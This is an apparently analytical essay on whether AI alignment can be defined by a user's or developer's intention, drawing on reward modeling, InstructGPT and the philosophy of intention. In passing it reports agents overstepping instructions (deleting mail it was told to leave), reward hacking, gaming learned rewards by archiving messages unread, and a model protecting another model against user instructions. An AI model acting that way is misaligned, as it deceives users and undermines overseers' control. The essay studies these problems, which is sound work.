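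Some moral views require only that people have enough of certain goods. These views are hard to reconcile with an agent that always prefers more reward to less, although researchers have designed agents called quantilizers that may be indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. Other views include rights, which rule out certain acts even when those acts would produce more good overall. Gabriel thought it might be difficult to guarantee that an agent guided mainly by optimization would respect rights. He also saw an obstacle for Kantian and contractualist theories, which require an agent to understand what a reason is and test it hypothetically. That obstacle looks smaller now than it did in 2020, because language models can discuss reasons and hypothetical cases at length, but respect for rights is still difficult to guarantee.

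The 2018 argument about the set of acceptable histories $H$ is a partial reply. Someone who believes in rights can define $H$ as the histories in which the agent violates nobody's rights. An agent that perfectly maximizes the matching reward will then never violate a right if it can avoid doing so. Someone who wants only a good-enough result can put every history with such a result into $H$ and reward them all equally, though the agent might still go to absurd lengths to make sure of getting one. Rewards can therefore express both views. But reward modeling learns scores from a person's choices instead of starting from $H$, and under the learned scores a large enough benefit can outweigh the violation of a right.

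Suppose the user never wants the agent to tell a lie in their name, whatever the benefit. Shown pairs of results that differ only in whether the agent lied, the user picks the honest one 99 times out of 100 and slips once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted difference in score is

$$r(\text{honest}) - r(\text{lie}) = \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6.$$

Suppose also that each additional answered message is worth one point. If the model adds up the points, a lie that gets five more messages answered gains 5 points and loses 4.6, so an agent that maximizes this score will tell the lie.

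The user can correct the model by comparing such trades and rejecting them. But the agent may next find a lie that saves ten messages, or fifty. The penalty for lying has to exceed the largest gain the agent could ever make by it, and a more capable agent will find larger gains. A user who would accept a lie for a large enough benefit has an easier job, because they only need to teach the model how large the benefit must be. The condition that people supply "enough feedback" is therefore much harder to meet for some moral views than for others.

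Leike and colleagues recognized a version of this problem, noting that later rewards can make up for even a large negative one. They suggested that agents could also learn side-constraints, with a separate model that would block forbidden actions outright instead of penalizing them. This is much closer to how rights work, but the person giving feedback must also understand which actions could lead to unacceptable results. Gabriel considered constrained optimization, a related technique, perhaps the most promising approach to rights. His reservations were that programmers must specify the constraints completely in advance and that agents tend to respect them only approximately. Learning the constraints from feedback would address the first reservation but not the second.

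The agnosticism claim also presupposes that the user has a definite intention to communicate. Leike and the programmer Wei Dai discussed this point ("Whether the user has a definite intention").

Even if current methods are not separate from values, Gabriel thought the simple thesis might still identify a sound design principle, namely that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values. Designers would have to work toward that compatibility instead of assuming they already had it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) adds a political reason for keeping methods separate from values. If developers can align a model to an arbitrary target, governments can regulate models with specifications too fuzzy to write as code. A technique that worked for only one moral theory would take the choice of target away from governments.

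### Whether the choice can wait

A reward model is of no use until somebody gives feedback, and whoever gives that feedback chooses the model's values. Engineers can later replace the model with one trained on different people's feedback, but until they do, the original choice affects everyone who uses or encounters the agent.

Gabriel looked at several methods that seem to avoid choosing values. An agent could imitate a moral expert or learn from large records of how people behave. Researchers could also let many agents interact in a simulated society and keep the most moral ones. He found that each method still requires a choice of values. Somebody has to pick the expert, decide whether the records should include the behavior of sociopaths and fundamentalists, or judge which simulated agents are the most moral. Observation alone also cannot settle what an AI ought to do, because people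 may be mistaken in what they do and believe. He concluded that the task was to find a fair way to select principles when people reasonably disagree, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines.

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to the introduction to his interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The question stayed open there as well. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, lists "deciding to whom these systems should be aligned" among the problems the company must solve to achieve its mission, but does not discuss it. By then, human feedback was already OpenAI's main technique for aligning the language models it offered to customers, so some people's judgments were shaping those models before the question of whose judgments should do so had been answered.

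Leike offered an answer in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a March 2023 essay on his blog. He suggested collecting value-laden questions that AI systems are likely to face. Small groups of ordinary people would discuss these questions with help from AI and try to answer them. A language model would learn from records of the discussions to simulate how such a group would deliberate about a new question. Other AI systems could then consult the simulation when they faced such a question.

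The essay's subtitle presents this as a step toward "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what humanity would wish if, among other things, people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. Korinek and Balwit classify Yudkowsky's idea as a form of social alignment. Leike is therefore taking up the question of how to combine preferences, which he and his co-authors had excluded in 2018, and he proposes to do it through discussion rather than calculation. Discussion could help in a case like the shared inbox, since Ann might change her mind after hearing why Ben dislikes clutter. But she might not, and the group may remain just as divided.

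The proposal also relies on the technical work it was meant to complement. The simulation has to be accurate, so the proposal assumes that a machine can learn how a group would deliberate, much as reward modeling assumes that it can learn a user's intentions. Before training starts, people still have to decide which society to draw the groups from, which questions to ask and what to do when groups disagree. These are questions about procedure, which may be easier to agree on than questions about abortion or free speech, and that fits Gabriel's view of the task.

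### Several people in the role of one

The user in the 2018 paper has a task in mind, judges the agent's work and also does much of a developer's work. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which the user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate those employees and gives instructions to the chief executive. One person might just manage all this for an agent that handles a single inbox, but that becomes implausible for an agent that must do many things for many people.

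One proposal in the paper already relies on people other than the user. Leike and colleagues suggest that existing films contain useful information about human intentions, which annotators could label. They put the total length of feature films at about 500,000 hours. At ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 an hour, the labels would cost about $50 million. That expense would not be justified for a single user's task, such as clearing an inbox, and the annotators would know nothing about that inbox. They could teach the reward model what people in general tend to want.

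Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to language models that OpenAI's customers were using. Leike was one of the team's leaders, and Christiano was a co-author. The team adopted the 2018 definition, saying that they trained models to act in accordance with the user's intention. About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train a set of models called InstructGPT. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85 percent of the time over those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training.

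In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues named the people who had shaped the result.

| Group | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| **Labelers**, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia | Wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers |
| **Researchers at OpenAI** | Wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room |
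| **Customers**, and in some cases their own users | Wrote most of the prompts |
| **OpenAI employees** | Supplied the first names for the waitlist from which OpenAI chose customers |

The customers were the users in the 2018 agenda's sense, because they had the tasks in mind. But labelers ranked the answers, and they had to infer what each customer intended from the text alone, without knowing where the prompt came from or what the customer would do with the answer. Often the customer also had end users of its own. Ouyang and colleagues mention a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

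The labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, whereas two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. This figure does not distinguish disagreements about what the customer meant from disagreements about what makes an answer good. A better guess at the customer's intention would resolve the first kind, but the second kind raises the question of whose values count. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so any disagreement over them could not be seen. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on the particular labelers. But Ouyang and colleagues called that experiment preliminary and said their labelers were clearly not representative of the people the models would affect.

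The InstructGPT paper also used "intention" broadly, to include both explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding bias, toxicity and other harm. This works for most requests, since someone who asks for a summary presumably wants a true one. It fails when a user deliberately asks for biased text, because that user has no implicit intention to avoid bias. InstructGPT usually complied with such requests, and when the prompt asked for maximum bias, its output was more toxic than that of GPT-3 models of equal size. Any intention that the model refuse would have to come from someone other than the user, such as the developer.

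Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody could train a system aligned with everyone's preferences at once, and they did not present the labelers, the customers or themselves as the right source of preferences. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but pointed out that a model adapted by one group could still affect everyone else.

### From the user to the developer

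Later definitions often replaced the user with someone else. OpenAI's 2022 account of its research referred to "human intent" without specifying whose, and again counted truthfulness, fairness and safety as implicit parts of that intent. In the same year, DeepMind's alignment team described a failure of intent alignment as an AI system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines alignment by the developer's intent rather than the user's, to simplify the discussion. It acknowledges that alignment in this sense could make a system more dangerous if the developer intends that, and that developers may be at odds with all other stakeholders.

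By 2025, Shah and colleagues, who include Tom Everitt and Shane Legg from the 2018 paper, were treating the user as a possible adversary. They define both misuse and misalignment by the developer's intent. Misuse occurs when the user intentionally has the AI cause harm that the developer does not want, and misalignment occurs when the AI knowingly causes such harm on its own. If the AI did not know that its actions would lead to harm, they call it a mistake. The inbox agent that deletes receipts because it believes there are copies would be making a mistake in this sense, though the paper is concerned with far greater harm.

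That scale helps explain the change. An AI system that helps a hacker attack a power grid may be doing what its user intends, so it would be aligned under a definition based on the user's intentions ("How intentions differ from interests" discusses harmful intentions). Shah and colleagues also group risks by the safeguards needed against them. Restricting access to a model can stop a malicious user, but a model with bad aims of its own requires better training and close monitoring.

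Defining alignment by the developer's intent can miss conflicts between the developer and the user. Suppose a developer wants the inbox agent to add an advertisement to every reply, but the user has told it not to. If the agent adds the advertisements, it violates the 2018 definition but does what the developer intends. The same is true of Mark's recommendation model if he is content with its effects. Korinek and Balwit's account of direct alignment avoids this conflict because its "operator" creates, runs and controls the system. They note that these could be separate parties, which would complicate alignment.

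The 2025 approach also leaves out problems involving many parties. Shah and colleagues refer to "multi-multi alignment", a term that David Krueger, another of the 2018 authors, used with Andrew Critch in 2020 for alignment between many people and many AI systems. They regard most harms from its failure as structural risks, which arise from interactions between several parties and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. They set these risks aside because each may need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions.

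A single definition of alignment can shift from the user's intentions to the developer's. In *Position*, a paper on competing meanings of "AI alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call one of these meanings "task reliability" and cite InstructGPT as a prominent example. They first describe it as reliably carrying out the tasks that users give, but then name the developer's intentions as the standard. They contrast it with "social judiciousness", which judges a system in its social setting by an outside standard, so a recommendation model can be misaligned even if it works exactly as its designers wish. More broadly, they object that apparently technical definitions conceal disagreements about values. The choice between user and developer is an example, since it determines whose complaints count as evidence of failure.

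User intention is still used as a standard, particularly in work on agents that act on someone's behalf. In a progress report of June 2026, METR rated incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded the scope and boundaries the user intended. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list it updates as it finds new cases, uses nearly the same measure but refers only to the agent's "intended scope", without specifying who intended it. Both measures depend on whether the agent knew it was overstepping. Summer Yue's agent deleted mail that she had told it not to touch without her confirmation, but by her account it had lost the instruction, so the incident would presumably rate low on this scale. METR uses the scale to grade incidents, not to define alignment as a whole.

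In a 2026 study of models from several companies, the AI company Anthropic measured two kinds of failure, each against a different standard. In what it calls agentic misalignment, a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a user's harmful request. The user's instructions are the standard for the first kind of failure but cannot be for the second, because the model fails by following them.

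## Whether the user has a definite intention

Any definition of alignment by intention, whether the user's or the developer's, presupposes that this person intends something definite. Leike and colleagues treated the intention as something the user already has and only needs to communicate. They expected that a large enough model with the right training algorithm could "extract" it from data. For this to work, three things have to be true:

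1. The intention exists before training starts.
2. It settles which of the agent's possible results count as intended.
3. The user has enough access to it to give feedback that reflects it.

A user can have access to an intention without being able to put it into words. Leike and colleagues made this point against a rival proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. This is a formal game in which the user and the agent start with the same guess about the user's reward function, the user then observes that function, and both act to maximize it. They objected that a user who could observe their own reward function could simply give it to the agent. They thought people are usually not very aware of all their preferences. Someone who can't say how a reply to an aunt should sound may still recognize at once that a draft is too stiff, and feedback requires only this kind of recognition.

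Requiring the intention to settle which results count is more demanding. If the intention defines the set of acceptable histories $H$, it has to determine whether every history the agent could produce is acceptable, including those nobody has imagined. It might be enough that some histories clearly fit the intention and others clearly violate it, with the rest left unsettled. An agent that can always stay among the histories that clearly fit doesn't need the unsettled ones to be classified. The unsettled histories matter only if events push the agent into them, or if they contain the most useful results.

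### Intentions as parts of unfinished plans

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, introduced the subject under three headings: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. A user who means to start the week with no email left to deal with has an intention for the future. Answering a message on purpose is an intentional action, and answering it to clear the inbox involves an intention in acting. Anscombe took intentional action as the basic case. Michael Bratman began instead with intentions for the future, so his account better fits a user who will leave the work to an agent.

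*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) treats an intention as a distinct state of mind, not just a strong desire. A person can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. People form intentions largely to coordinate what they do over time and with others, so a person should be able to carry out all of their intentions together, given what they believe about the world.

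Bratman also observed that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. Suppose the user would be just as happy to file old newsletters as to delete them, and has not decided. An agent that knew everything this user wanted and believed still could not work out which they intend, because they don't yet intend either.

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A plan usually starts out sketchy, and according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of his later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman thinks rationality requires people to fill in the details when the time comes. Someone who intends to fly to Japan in the spring has made a commitment, even if they haven't chosen a date or a hotel.

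In a footnote to the 1984 paper, Bratman suggests that one might describe a plan as a partial function from circumstances to actions. A partial function gives an output for some inputs and none for others. A policy in the 2018 setup, by contrast, covers every history, because the agent always does something, even if it only waits. Training therefore produces an agent that acts in all the situations the user's plan does not cover. Suppose the plan covers the receipts and the quick messages but not ten others, each of which the agent could keep, file or delete. There are

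$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

ways to complete the plan. All of them are consistent with what the user has decided so far, and some would infuriate the user.

A person can also do something intentionally without having intended to do it. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, so trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, and Bratman concludes that he hit it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit target 1. His attitude to target 2 was the same, so he would have had to intend to hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible. Since his strategy was rational, he must have intended something less specific, such as trying to hit each target.

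Bratman says that hitting target 1 lay within the "motivational potential" of that less specific intention. Similarly, a user might have an agent write to two plumbers, intending to hire whichever can come on Monday. If the agent hires the first, the result is fine, although the user never intended to hire that plumber in particular. But Bratman calls the term a placeholder for the fact that an intention can lead to intentional actions beyond its own content. A fuller theory would have to explain which ones.

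### One result under many descriptions

Anscombe pointed out that a single action has many descriptions. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. An action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with the same blow.

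Anscombe's test for whether an action is intentional is whether one can ask the person "Why?" and get a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing. In her best-known example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the supply to kill the murderous party leaders who live there. The pump also clicks out a rhythm. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from the University of Notre Dame, applies the test to the poisoning and the rhythm. The man can explain that he is poisoning the leaders because he wants better people in power, but when asked why he is tapping out a rhythm, he can only reply that he hadn't realized he was.

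When the inbox agent deletes a message, it may be clearing the inbox and also destroying the only copy of a contract. A user who intended to clear the inbox did not necessarily intend to destroy the contract. This makes histories harder to sort, because each one can be described in countless ways and the user had only a few in mind. To decide whether a history belongs in $H$, someone has to know which of the other true descriptions would spoil the result.

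### Intending that an agent act

The user intends that the agent, not the user, clear the inbox. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can strictly intend another's action. Ferrero, in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions*, quotes Annette Baier's claim that a person's intentions must concern "my own future actions". People do speak of intending that something happen, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that one can rephrase this as intending to bring it about. On this reading, the user intends to bring about a clear inbox and uses the agent to do so.

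Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, describes intentions as attitudes that settle what a person was deliberating about. This raises a further difficulty, because it is hard to see how one person's intention could settle a matter that another is free to decide. Bratman denies that people can intend only their own actions, since a parent can intend that a child tidy a room. One can accept both points if the parent has good reason to expect the child to obey. The parent doesn't have to be certain. Bratman says that he can intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while doubting that he will remember. He could have this intention even if he believed he wouldn't stop, though it would ordinarily be irrational.

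A user who gives a simple program an exact command settles nearly everything it will do. When the agent is capable and the task is broad, the user settles at most that the task gets done, and the agent chooses how to do it. If Velleman is right, the user can't have intended the agent's choices before learning of them, so the 2018 definition can't sensibly require that the user intended everything the agent does. The phrase "in accordance with" allows a looser relation, but Leike and colleagues did not say what it is.

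### Move 37, a novel and an email at three in the morning

Leike and colleagues wanted their definition to allow results like AlphaGo's 37th move, which nobody had in mind. AlphaGo's builders intended it to win at Go. That intention was definite enough to cover the move, because every possible game is either a win or not, even if no one has ever played it. Bratman describes a skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot. The player knows that the shot requires stopping on his left foot, but the stop is not part of what he intends. His plans stay at a level of abstraction that suits his skill. AlphaGo's builders likewise planned at the level of winning, although the skill was the machine's rather than their own.

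However, the goal of winning is not enough to distinguish move 37 from a hack. Leike and colleagues contrast the move with exploiting a bug in a simulator. If AlphaGo had won by crashing its opponent's clock, it would also have met the goal of winning, but not in the way anyone intended, which was by playing Go. The rules of Go specify what counts as playing, but few tasks that people want agents to do have such rules. Move 37 is therefore an easy case, and it doesn't show that an intention can distinguish brilliance from cheating in tasks without written rules.

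The fantasy novel that Leike and colleagues imagine has no such rules. A user may intend the book to be gripping and well written without having thought about the plot. Suppose the agent produces two drafts, one in which the heroine dies and one in which she becomes queen. If the user would be content with either, it does no harm that their intention left the ending open. But the user might read both and strongly prefer the one in which she dies. They may have liked tragic endings all along and realized it only when they read the drafts. Or they may have formed the preference while reading, in which case there was nothing for the agent to discover beforehand. The user would choose the same draft in both cases, so the choice can't show which explanation is right.

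Recursive reward modeling makes these gaps in the user's intentions larger. Leike and colleagues expect users who come to trust their assistants to leave more and more details "to be filled in" by automated systems. They also say that the more complex a task is, the more details the agent needs to know about the user's intentions. Yet the user is likely to have decided the fewest details on the most complex tasks.

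Side effects that the user never considered raise a different problem. Suppose the inbox agent sends all the quick replies at three on Sunday morning, and the notifications wake a colleague. This is unintended in the sense that the user did not intend it, but so is almost everything an agent does. Bratman's marathon runner expects the race to wear down his sneakers, yet he doesn't intend to wear them down. He plans how to reach the track by nine, but makes no plans for wearing down his shoes. He can still run the marathon as intended, so behavior can accord with an intention without every effect being intended.

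In a stricter sense, an effect is unintended if it conflicts with something the user intends. Intentions can be negative and general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who intends not to be hit by a car while walking home. If a user intends not to disturb colleagues at night, the early replies violate that intention. But a user who never thought about notifications may have no intention that covers them, even though they would have objected. Leike and colleagues rely on this kind of hypothetical objection when they trace side effects and similar problems to an understanding of "what the user would *not* want the agent to do". Such an objection expresses a hypothetical preference ("How intentions differ from preferences"), so the definition needs more than the user's actual intentions to count the woken colleague as a failure.

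### The exchange between Wei Dai and Leike

Wei Dai raised a more general version of the problem in the discussion after the agenda was announced in November 2018. He asked how DeepMind's safety team viewed the fact that human users are not safe in general. He argued that people's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and that it may fail if someone quickly moves them far outside that range. A very intelligent AI could do this by heavily modifying the user's environment in pursuit of its rewards. He thought this might count as a form of reward hacking, but he found no mention of it in the paper. He also asked whether solving this problem was part of the agenda, or of DeepMind's responsibility for safety in general.

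Leike replied that the problem was obviously important. Anyone who puts a person in the loop must be confident that the person is aligned, or at least that they notice when their judgment is unreliable and then ask for help or defer to another process. DeepMind was thinking about this, but it was outside the scope of the paper, which concentrated on aligning one agent with one user because the team considered that the hardest technical part of alignment.

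Wei Dai was glad to hear that the team was working on the unreliability of human judgment. But he thought it was unnatural to place the problem outside the setting of one agent and one user, because there were probably ways to address it within that setting. He also argued that without understanding how people are unsafe, it is hard even to define what it means to align an agent with a single user.

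Wei Dai argued by analogy, using a user that is itself an AI. This user has learned only a partial utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Its scores are reasonable within a narrow region, but outside it they are a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolations. A second agent tries to help by finding the outcome with the highest score, and ends up outside the region where the scores make sense. A naive definition of alignment implies that this agent is aligned with the user, since it did what the user's utility function favors. He expected many people to find that conclusion unacceptable.

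A small calculation shows why a more capable helper makes this worse. Suppose the best familiar option scores 9 out of 10, and every unfamiliar option gets a random score between 0 and 10. If the helper considers ten unfamiliar options, the chance that at least one scores above 9 is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

If the helper considers a hundred options, the chance is about 0.99997. A helper that can think of more options will almost certainly leave the familiar region for an option whose high score is meaningless.

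Wei Dai ended with what he thought was the best version of Leike's position, which was that nobody yet knew how to align an agent even with a user assumed to be safe, and that solving this easier problem might provide tools or practice for the full one. If that was Leike's position, Dai wanted the team to say so, and to say which problems would remain if they succeeded, so that alignment would not look easier than it is.

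Leike's division is a reasonable way to organize research, as Wei Dai largely conceded. But Dai's objection to the definition stands, because his example has one agent and one user and so falls within the paper's scope. The paper's remedies only partly address this objection. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could defer to the user, or act cautiously, when its reward model is very uncertain. That would work when the user's honest answer is "I don't know", but not when the user confidently gives an arbitrary answer, because the reward model could predict that answer correctly without being uncertain. How often this happens depends on the task. An agent that only handles email rarely puts its user in unfamiliar situations, while one that runs a company or redesigns a city might do so constantly.

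### Acting where nobody has formed an intention

An agent can face choices about which its user has no definite intention, even if it does not transform the world. Gabriel points out that powerful AI systems may work too fast for people to direct them continuously. They would then have to make sound decisions in unforeseen situations "without explicit instructions or well-formed intentions from a human operator". He cites Bratman's view that people fill in their plans as needed, and infers that a fast system could face choices that a person's explicit intentions only partly settle.

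Suppose that late on Sunday evening an airline writes that it has canceled the user's Monday flight but will hold a seat on an earlier one until midnight. The user is asleep. They intend to travel on Monday and to have a clear inbox, but have no intention about getting up at four to catch a plane. Accepting the seat would commit them to something they never considered, but waiting would let the offer lapse. Gabriel distinguishes two relevant visions of successful alignment. In one, a person always provides coherent, continuous direction, and the agent is more like a tool that carries it out. In the other, such direction is unlikely to be available, so the agent needs a more robust capacity to make moral decisions itself.

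A later forum post argued that people and institutions have no coherent, unified intent. According to the post, every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so an AI trying to follow its developers' intent must either use its own judgment or ask. The answer will be ambiguous too, so at some point the AI must decide to stop asking and act. It must also resolve conflicts between instructions, such as summarizing a document without leaving out anything important, and distinguish what the developers want at the moment from what they would endorse on reflection. The author concluded that an AI able to do all this would in effect be carrying out its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI that fell short would at some point diverge from what they wanted.

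Seth Herd, whose work the post discussed, agreed that long-term intent alignment is "pretty much incoherent", because people don't have many long-term intentions. He suggested an exception for an AI that follows intent only where it exists. He used "intent alignment" more narrowly, to mean following a person's instructions in the short term as that person intended them. The post's author replied that similar problems arise in the short term, for instance when a rogue programmer takes over the channel through which the AI receives instructions.

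That reply is about whose intention the AI should follow, so it does not rebut Herd's main point. People do form short-term intentions, which are often clear enough to act on but can also be incomplete, as the canceled flight shows. An AI that follows intentions only where they exist still needs a rule for the other cases, such as waking the user or taking the action that is easiest to undo. Someone other than the user will usually have to choose that rule.

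### Reconstructing the intention afterward

If an intention has gaps, people can fill them after seeing the outcome and then believe that they intended this all along. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises this as an objection to defining alignment by intention. Intentions are easy to reconstruct in hindsight because nobody can observe them directly and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone establishes the relevant intention independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harm "unintended", and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure instead of a testable property.

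Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its action might reasonably have counted as aligned, given what people knew and intended then. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based on eventual consequences would classify the original system as misaligned after the fact. He prefers the approach of negligence law, where an action is judged by what was knowable at the time, and he thinks alignment should likewise be judged against intentions or other targets fixed in advance.

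The same problem affects successes, because it is easy to say afterward that a surprising result was what people wanted. That claim holds up for move 37, since the builders had fixed the goal and the rules before the game. It may not hold up for the novel, because a user who loves the tragic ending might sincerely report having wanted a tragedy from the start, and nothing they said beforehand would confirm or refute it.

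Großmann's remedy can mean setting the standard in advance, but not listing every acceptable result, since no one could have listed move 37. The user of the inbox agent could write down that nobody should lose information they need and that no reply should go out at night. An observer could then check the agent's work against these standards without asking the user what they had meant.

### Completing the plan during training

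The best defense of the 2018 definition is that an intention can be definite without being detailed. A shopper who intends to spend less than $20 has already ruled out a $23.40 basket, even if they never thought of that basket. Many standards are vaguer than a price limit but work similarly. People apply the concept of a cat to animals they have never seen, and a user's standard of good prose may cover novels nobody has written yet. If the user has such a standard and can apply it on seeing a result, the intention exists before training, covers results no one foresaw and is accessible enough for feedback. Whether people's feedback reflects such standards is a separate question, and the evidence on it is discussed in "Whether feedback can reveal an intention".

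Where the user has no standard yet, feedback during training can help to create one. On Bratman's account this is not a defect, because people normally commit to a plan first and work out the details later. The user who chooses between two endings is completing the plan for the novel. It then matters less that the intention did not exist before training, as long as it exists before the agent acts on it in earnest. This also answers part of Großmann's charge, because the user judges a draft after it is written but before the book is finished, so the judgment can serve as a fixed standard for what the agent does next.

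Some of the techniques Leike and colleagues propose suit this purpose well. An agent that plans ahead could ask the user about outcomes that have not happened yet. Designers could also split the agent in two, so that one part writes a plan in ordinary language and the other carries it out after the user has reviewed and approved it. A user who read "send 40 replies at 3 a.m." would probably think of the sleeping colleague. But Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here, because the plan could describe the same action as "send 40 replies", which would give the user no reason to object.

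This defense creates a problem for the 2018 paper's first assumption, that a machine can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. If the user decides only because the agent asked, there was no earlier decision for the reward model to get right or wrong, and the agent's choice of question may have shaped the answer. Großmann warns of a similar effect on a larger scale, in which AI systems influence the preferences that people later use to judge them.

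One can still check whether such an answer has become an intention. Bratman holds that intentions are stable, meaning that people tend not to reconsider them without a reason. If the user approves on Friday of filing the newsletters, and gives the same answer on Tuesday when the options are in a different order, the agent can act on that answer. If the answer changes with the order, the user has not yet decided, and asking more often will not show what they intended on Friday.

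## Whether feedback can reveal an intention

A user who knows exactly what they want still has to communicate it to the machine. Leike and colleagues expected that a reward model could learn the user's intention from feedback, since people learn each other's intentions and machine learning can handle fuzzy concepts such as "cat" and "dog".

But people usually have more information than a reward model that starts from nothing, which has only the feedback. A colleague who agrees to clear the user's inbox, for example, has cleared one before, can ask questions, and knows what most people would hate to lose. Leike and colleagues hoped the problem might be easier for agents that had already learned about cooperation, fairness and other people's minds while learning broad real-world tasks, because the user would then have less to explain. Today's language models fit that hope fairly well. OpenAI's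 o3, for instance, could tell METR that its own hack violated the user's intention.

The comparison with classifying cats and dogs is weaker. A program that mislabels one picture in a hundred is still useful, because nobody is searching for the pictures it gets wrong. An agent that maximizes a learned reward in effect searches for the reward model's errors, since some of them produce high rewards. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks do poorly on inputs unlike their training data and that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool them. They said these problems were relevant to their assumption but didn't contradict it. They also noted that the usual networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the estimated reward can grow without limit as inputs become more extreme.

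The accuracy that counts as "sufficiently high" depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization of an imperfect reward first improved performance on a gold-standard measure and then reduced it.

A user's choice between two results also differs from a label such as "cat", which names the concept the program should learn. The choice does not state the user's intention, so the reward model has to infer it from many such choices.

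### What a reward model can learn from a comparison

Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by $e^{r(A)}$ gives an equivalent form, which shows that only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

A program fits the reward model by comparing these predictions with the choices a person actually made. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A choice assigned 73 percent adds 0.31 to the total penalty, and one assigned 5 percent adds 3.0. The program adjusts the scores to make the total as small as it can.

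In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scored a video clip by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs the person could not compare. They also assumed people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make some errors even when the right answer is obvious.

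The inbox shows how much a comparison can leave open. Count the messages in units of ten, and suppose for simplicity that the user wants them answered. The agent could produce three results:

| Result | Units answered | Units gone from view |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 4 |
| **B** | 3 | 3 |
| **C** (archives messages unread) | 0 | 4 |

One candidate reward function gives a point for each unit answered, and another gives a point for each unit gone from view. Both give A a one-point lead over B, so both predict

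$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3-4}} \approx 0.73.$$

The user could compare results like A and B a thousand times without producing any evidence for one candidate over the other. But the two candidates give very different probabilities that the user would prefer C to B. If answers count, $P(C \text{ over } B) = 1/(1 + e^{3-0}) \approx 0.05$. If disappearance counts, the probability is again 0.73. An agent trained on the second candidate would get as much reward from C as from A, and archiving is less work than answering.

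Comparing B with C would help distinguish the two candidates. If they start out equally likely and the user picks B, the probability that answers count rises from 50 to 78 percent. A second, independent choice of B raises it to 93 percent. But the user has to see a result like C first, which in the 2018 loop normally happens when the agent tries archiving and the user notices.

Ruling out disappearance still leaves other candidates. An agent could answer all forty messages with "Thanks, noted," which earns full marks if any reply counts as an answer. The user would have to see and reject that result too. A comparison of two results can eliminate a candidate only if the candidates rank those results differently, so the amount of feedback matters less than whether it covers the results an agent might have an incentive to produce.

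### Telling goals from mistakes

A machine could also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the answer is ambiguous, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behavior is best. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different situations can remove much of the remaining ambiguity.

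Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a kind of ambiguity that more watching cannot remove. They represent a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

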